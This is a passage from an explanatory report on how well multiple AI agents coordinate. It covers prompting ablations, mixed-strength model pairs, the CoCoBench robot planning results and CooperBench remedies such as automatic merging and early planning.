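| Stage | What the agents should do | Share of the tax recovered without this instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Rely only on facts that one of them has received | 27.7% |
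| Querying | Ask the partner for specific missing facts | 18.4% |
| Integration | Set out the facts from both sides before deciding | 36.3% |
| Re-derivation | Work through a proposed answer again before accepting it | 9.9% |

Removing the instruction to work through the answer again was the most harmful. Removing the integration instruction made almost no difference, even though failure to integrate had been the best single predictor of the tax in ordinary conversations. The two problems usually occurred together, so they are hard to separate by observation. The table's confidence intervals are also wide, so the ranking of the instructions is uncertain.

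These prompts improved the results without changing the models or their rewards, so some of the loss came from agents not using skills they already had unless prompted. Khatua and colleagues gained much less from revising their prompts, but those prompts focused on avoiding conflicting edits.

Sun and colleagues also paired strong models with a weak one. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.87, and two copies of GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.35. A mixed pair averaged 0.73, above the midpoint of 0.61 but well below the Claude pair. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the same pattern when paired with GPT-4.1 nano. A strong partner can evidently make up for some of a weak partner's mistakes, although the study covers only three combinations.

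In a related result, Davidson and colleagues report that much of the gap closed when a stronger model took part in the first few turns and then handed over to a weaker one. Agents settle how to describe the maze in those first turns, so good choices there may prevent later misunderstandings like the one over rows and columns.

### One planner for several robots

Newer models have achieved much higher scores on a test of coordination in simulated homes. Chen, Xie and colleagues reported in *CoCoBench* (August 2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 84.8% of 897 household tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 in 78.5%. But in this part of the study, a single planner saw through every robot's camera and chose every robot's actions. The scores therefore reflect how well one model can organise several robots when it has no partner to misunderstand.

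The tasks require teams of two to four robots to coordinate in four ways.

| What the robots must do | GPT-5.6 Sol's success |
|---|---|
| Divide independent jobs, such as putting away different items | 57.3% |
| Act in the right order, such as closing a cabinet only once it is full | 90.2% |
| Take turns with a single knife | 96.5% |
| Pass objects to each other by way of a table or container | 94.2% |

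Chen and colleagues then compared a single planner with separate agents on 240 of the tasks. Averaged over four models, the single planner succeeded in 48.0% of cases. Separate agents succeeded in 39.6% with messages and 36.7% without them, so messages closed only about a quarter of the gap. These averages do not show how well several separate GPT-5.6 Sol agents would do.

The gap may also have more than one cause. A single planner sees everything, but it also moves one robot at a time and observes the result before choosing the next action. Separate agents all choose at once, so two of them can reach for the same knife. Removing the images but keeping the text descriptions of the task and available actions did not lower the average score, so poor vision does not explain the gap.

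Averaged over all 11 models, success with a single planner fell from 48.8% for two robots to 43.1% for four. So larger teams can be harder to organise even when agents don't have to exchange messages. The decline was much smaller than in the 46-task programming test, but the tests differ too much to attribute the difference to communication.

### Leaving less to agree on

Some remedies reduce how much the agents have to agree on. The simplest one measured in *CooperBench* is automatic merging, which keeps both versions of conflicting lines without requiring any agreement. When the agents sent no messages, it raised the five-model average from 8.6% to 16.9%. Adding messages to the ordinary merge raised the average only to 10.7%. However, automatic merging cannot help when the two versions contradict each other.

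Dividing a file in advance also seems to reduce conflicting edits. Pairs had conflicts in 29.4% of attempts when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The difference held in seven of eight groups of tasks sorted by difficulty, so early planning on easier tasks does not fully explain it. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often. But the researchers did not randomly assign agents to plan early, and fewer conflicts did not lead to more success overall.

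Both options had to fit into one definition of the grouping function, so dividing the lines would not have solved the problem. The second agent had offered to wait until the first had finished, but it still could not see the finished code. Scheduling the merges would solve this by letting the second agent start from the first agent's tested changes. In *CooperBench*, however, the program merged the changes only after both agents had finished.

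Khatua and colleagues recommend commitments that a partner can check, such as pasting the exact definition of a function into a message. They saw specific commitments in some successful attempts, but did not test whether requiring them raises the success rate. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, also suggests regular checks on how well the code fits together.

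Developers can avoid coordination problems by giving the whole job to one agent when one agent can do it. *TeamBench* (2026) found that teams did better than single agents on tasks where single agents struggled, but worse where single agents already performed well. In the study's 40 sessions with people, those who worked with agents often slipped into approving the agents' work quickly, while teams of people put more effort into sharing the information that each member lacked.
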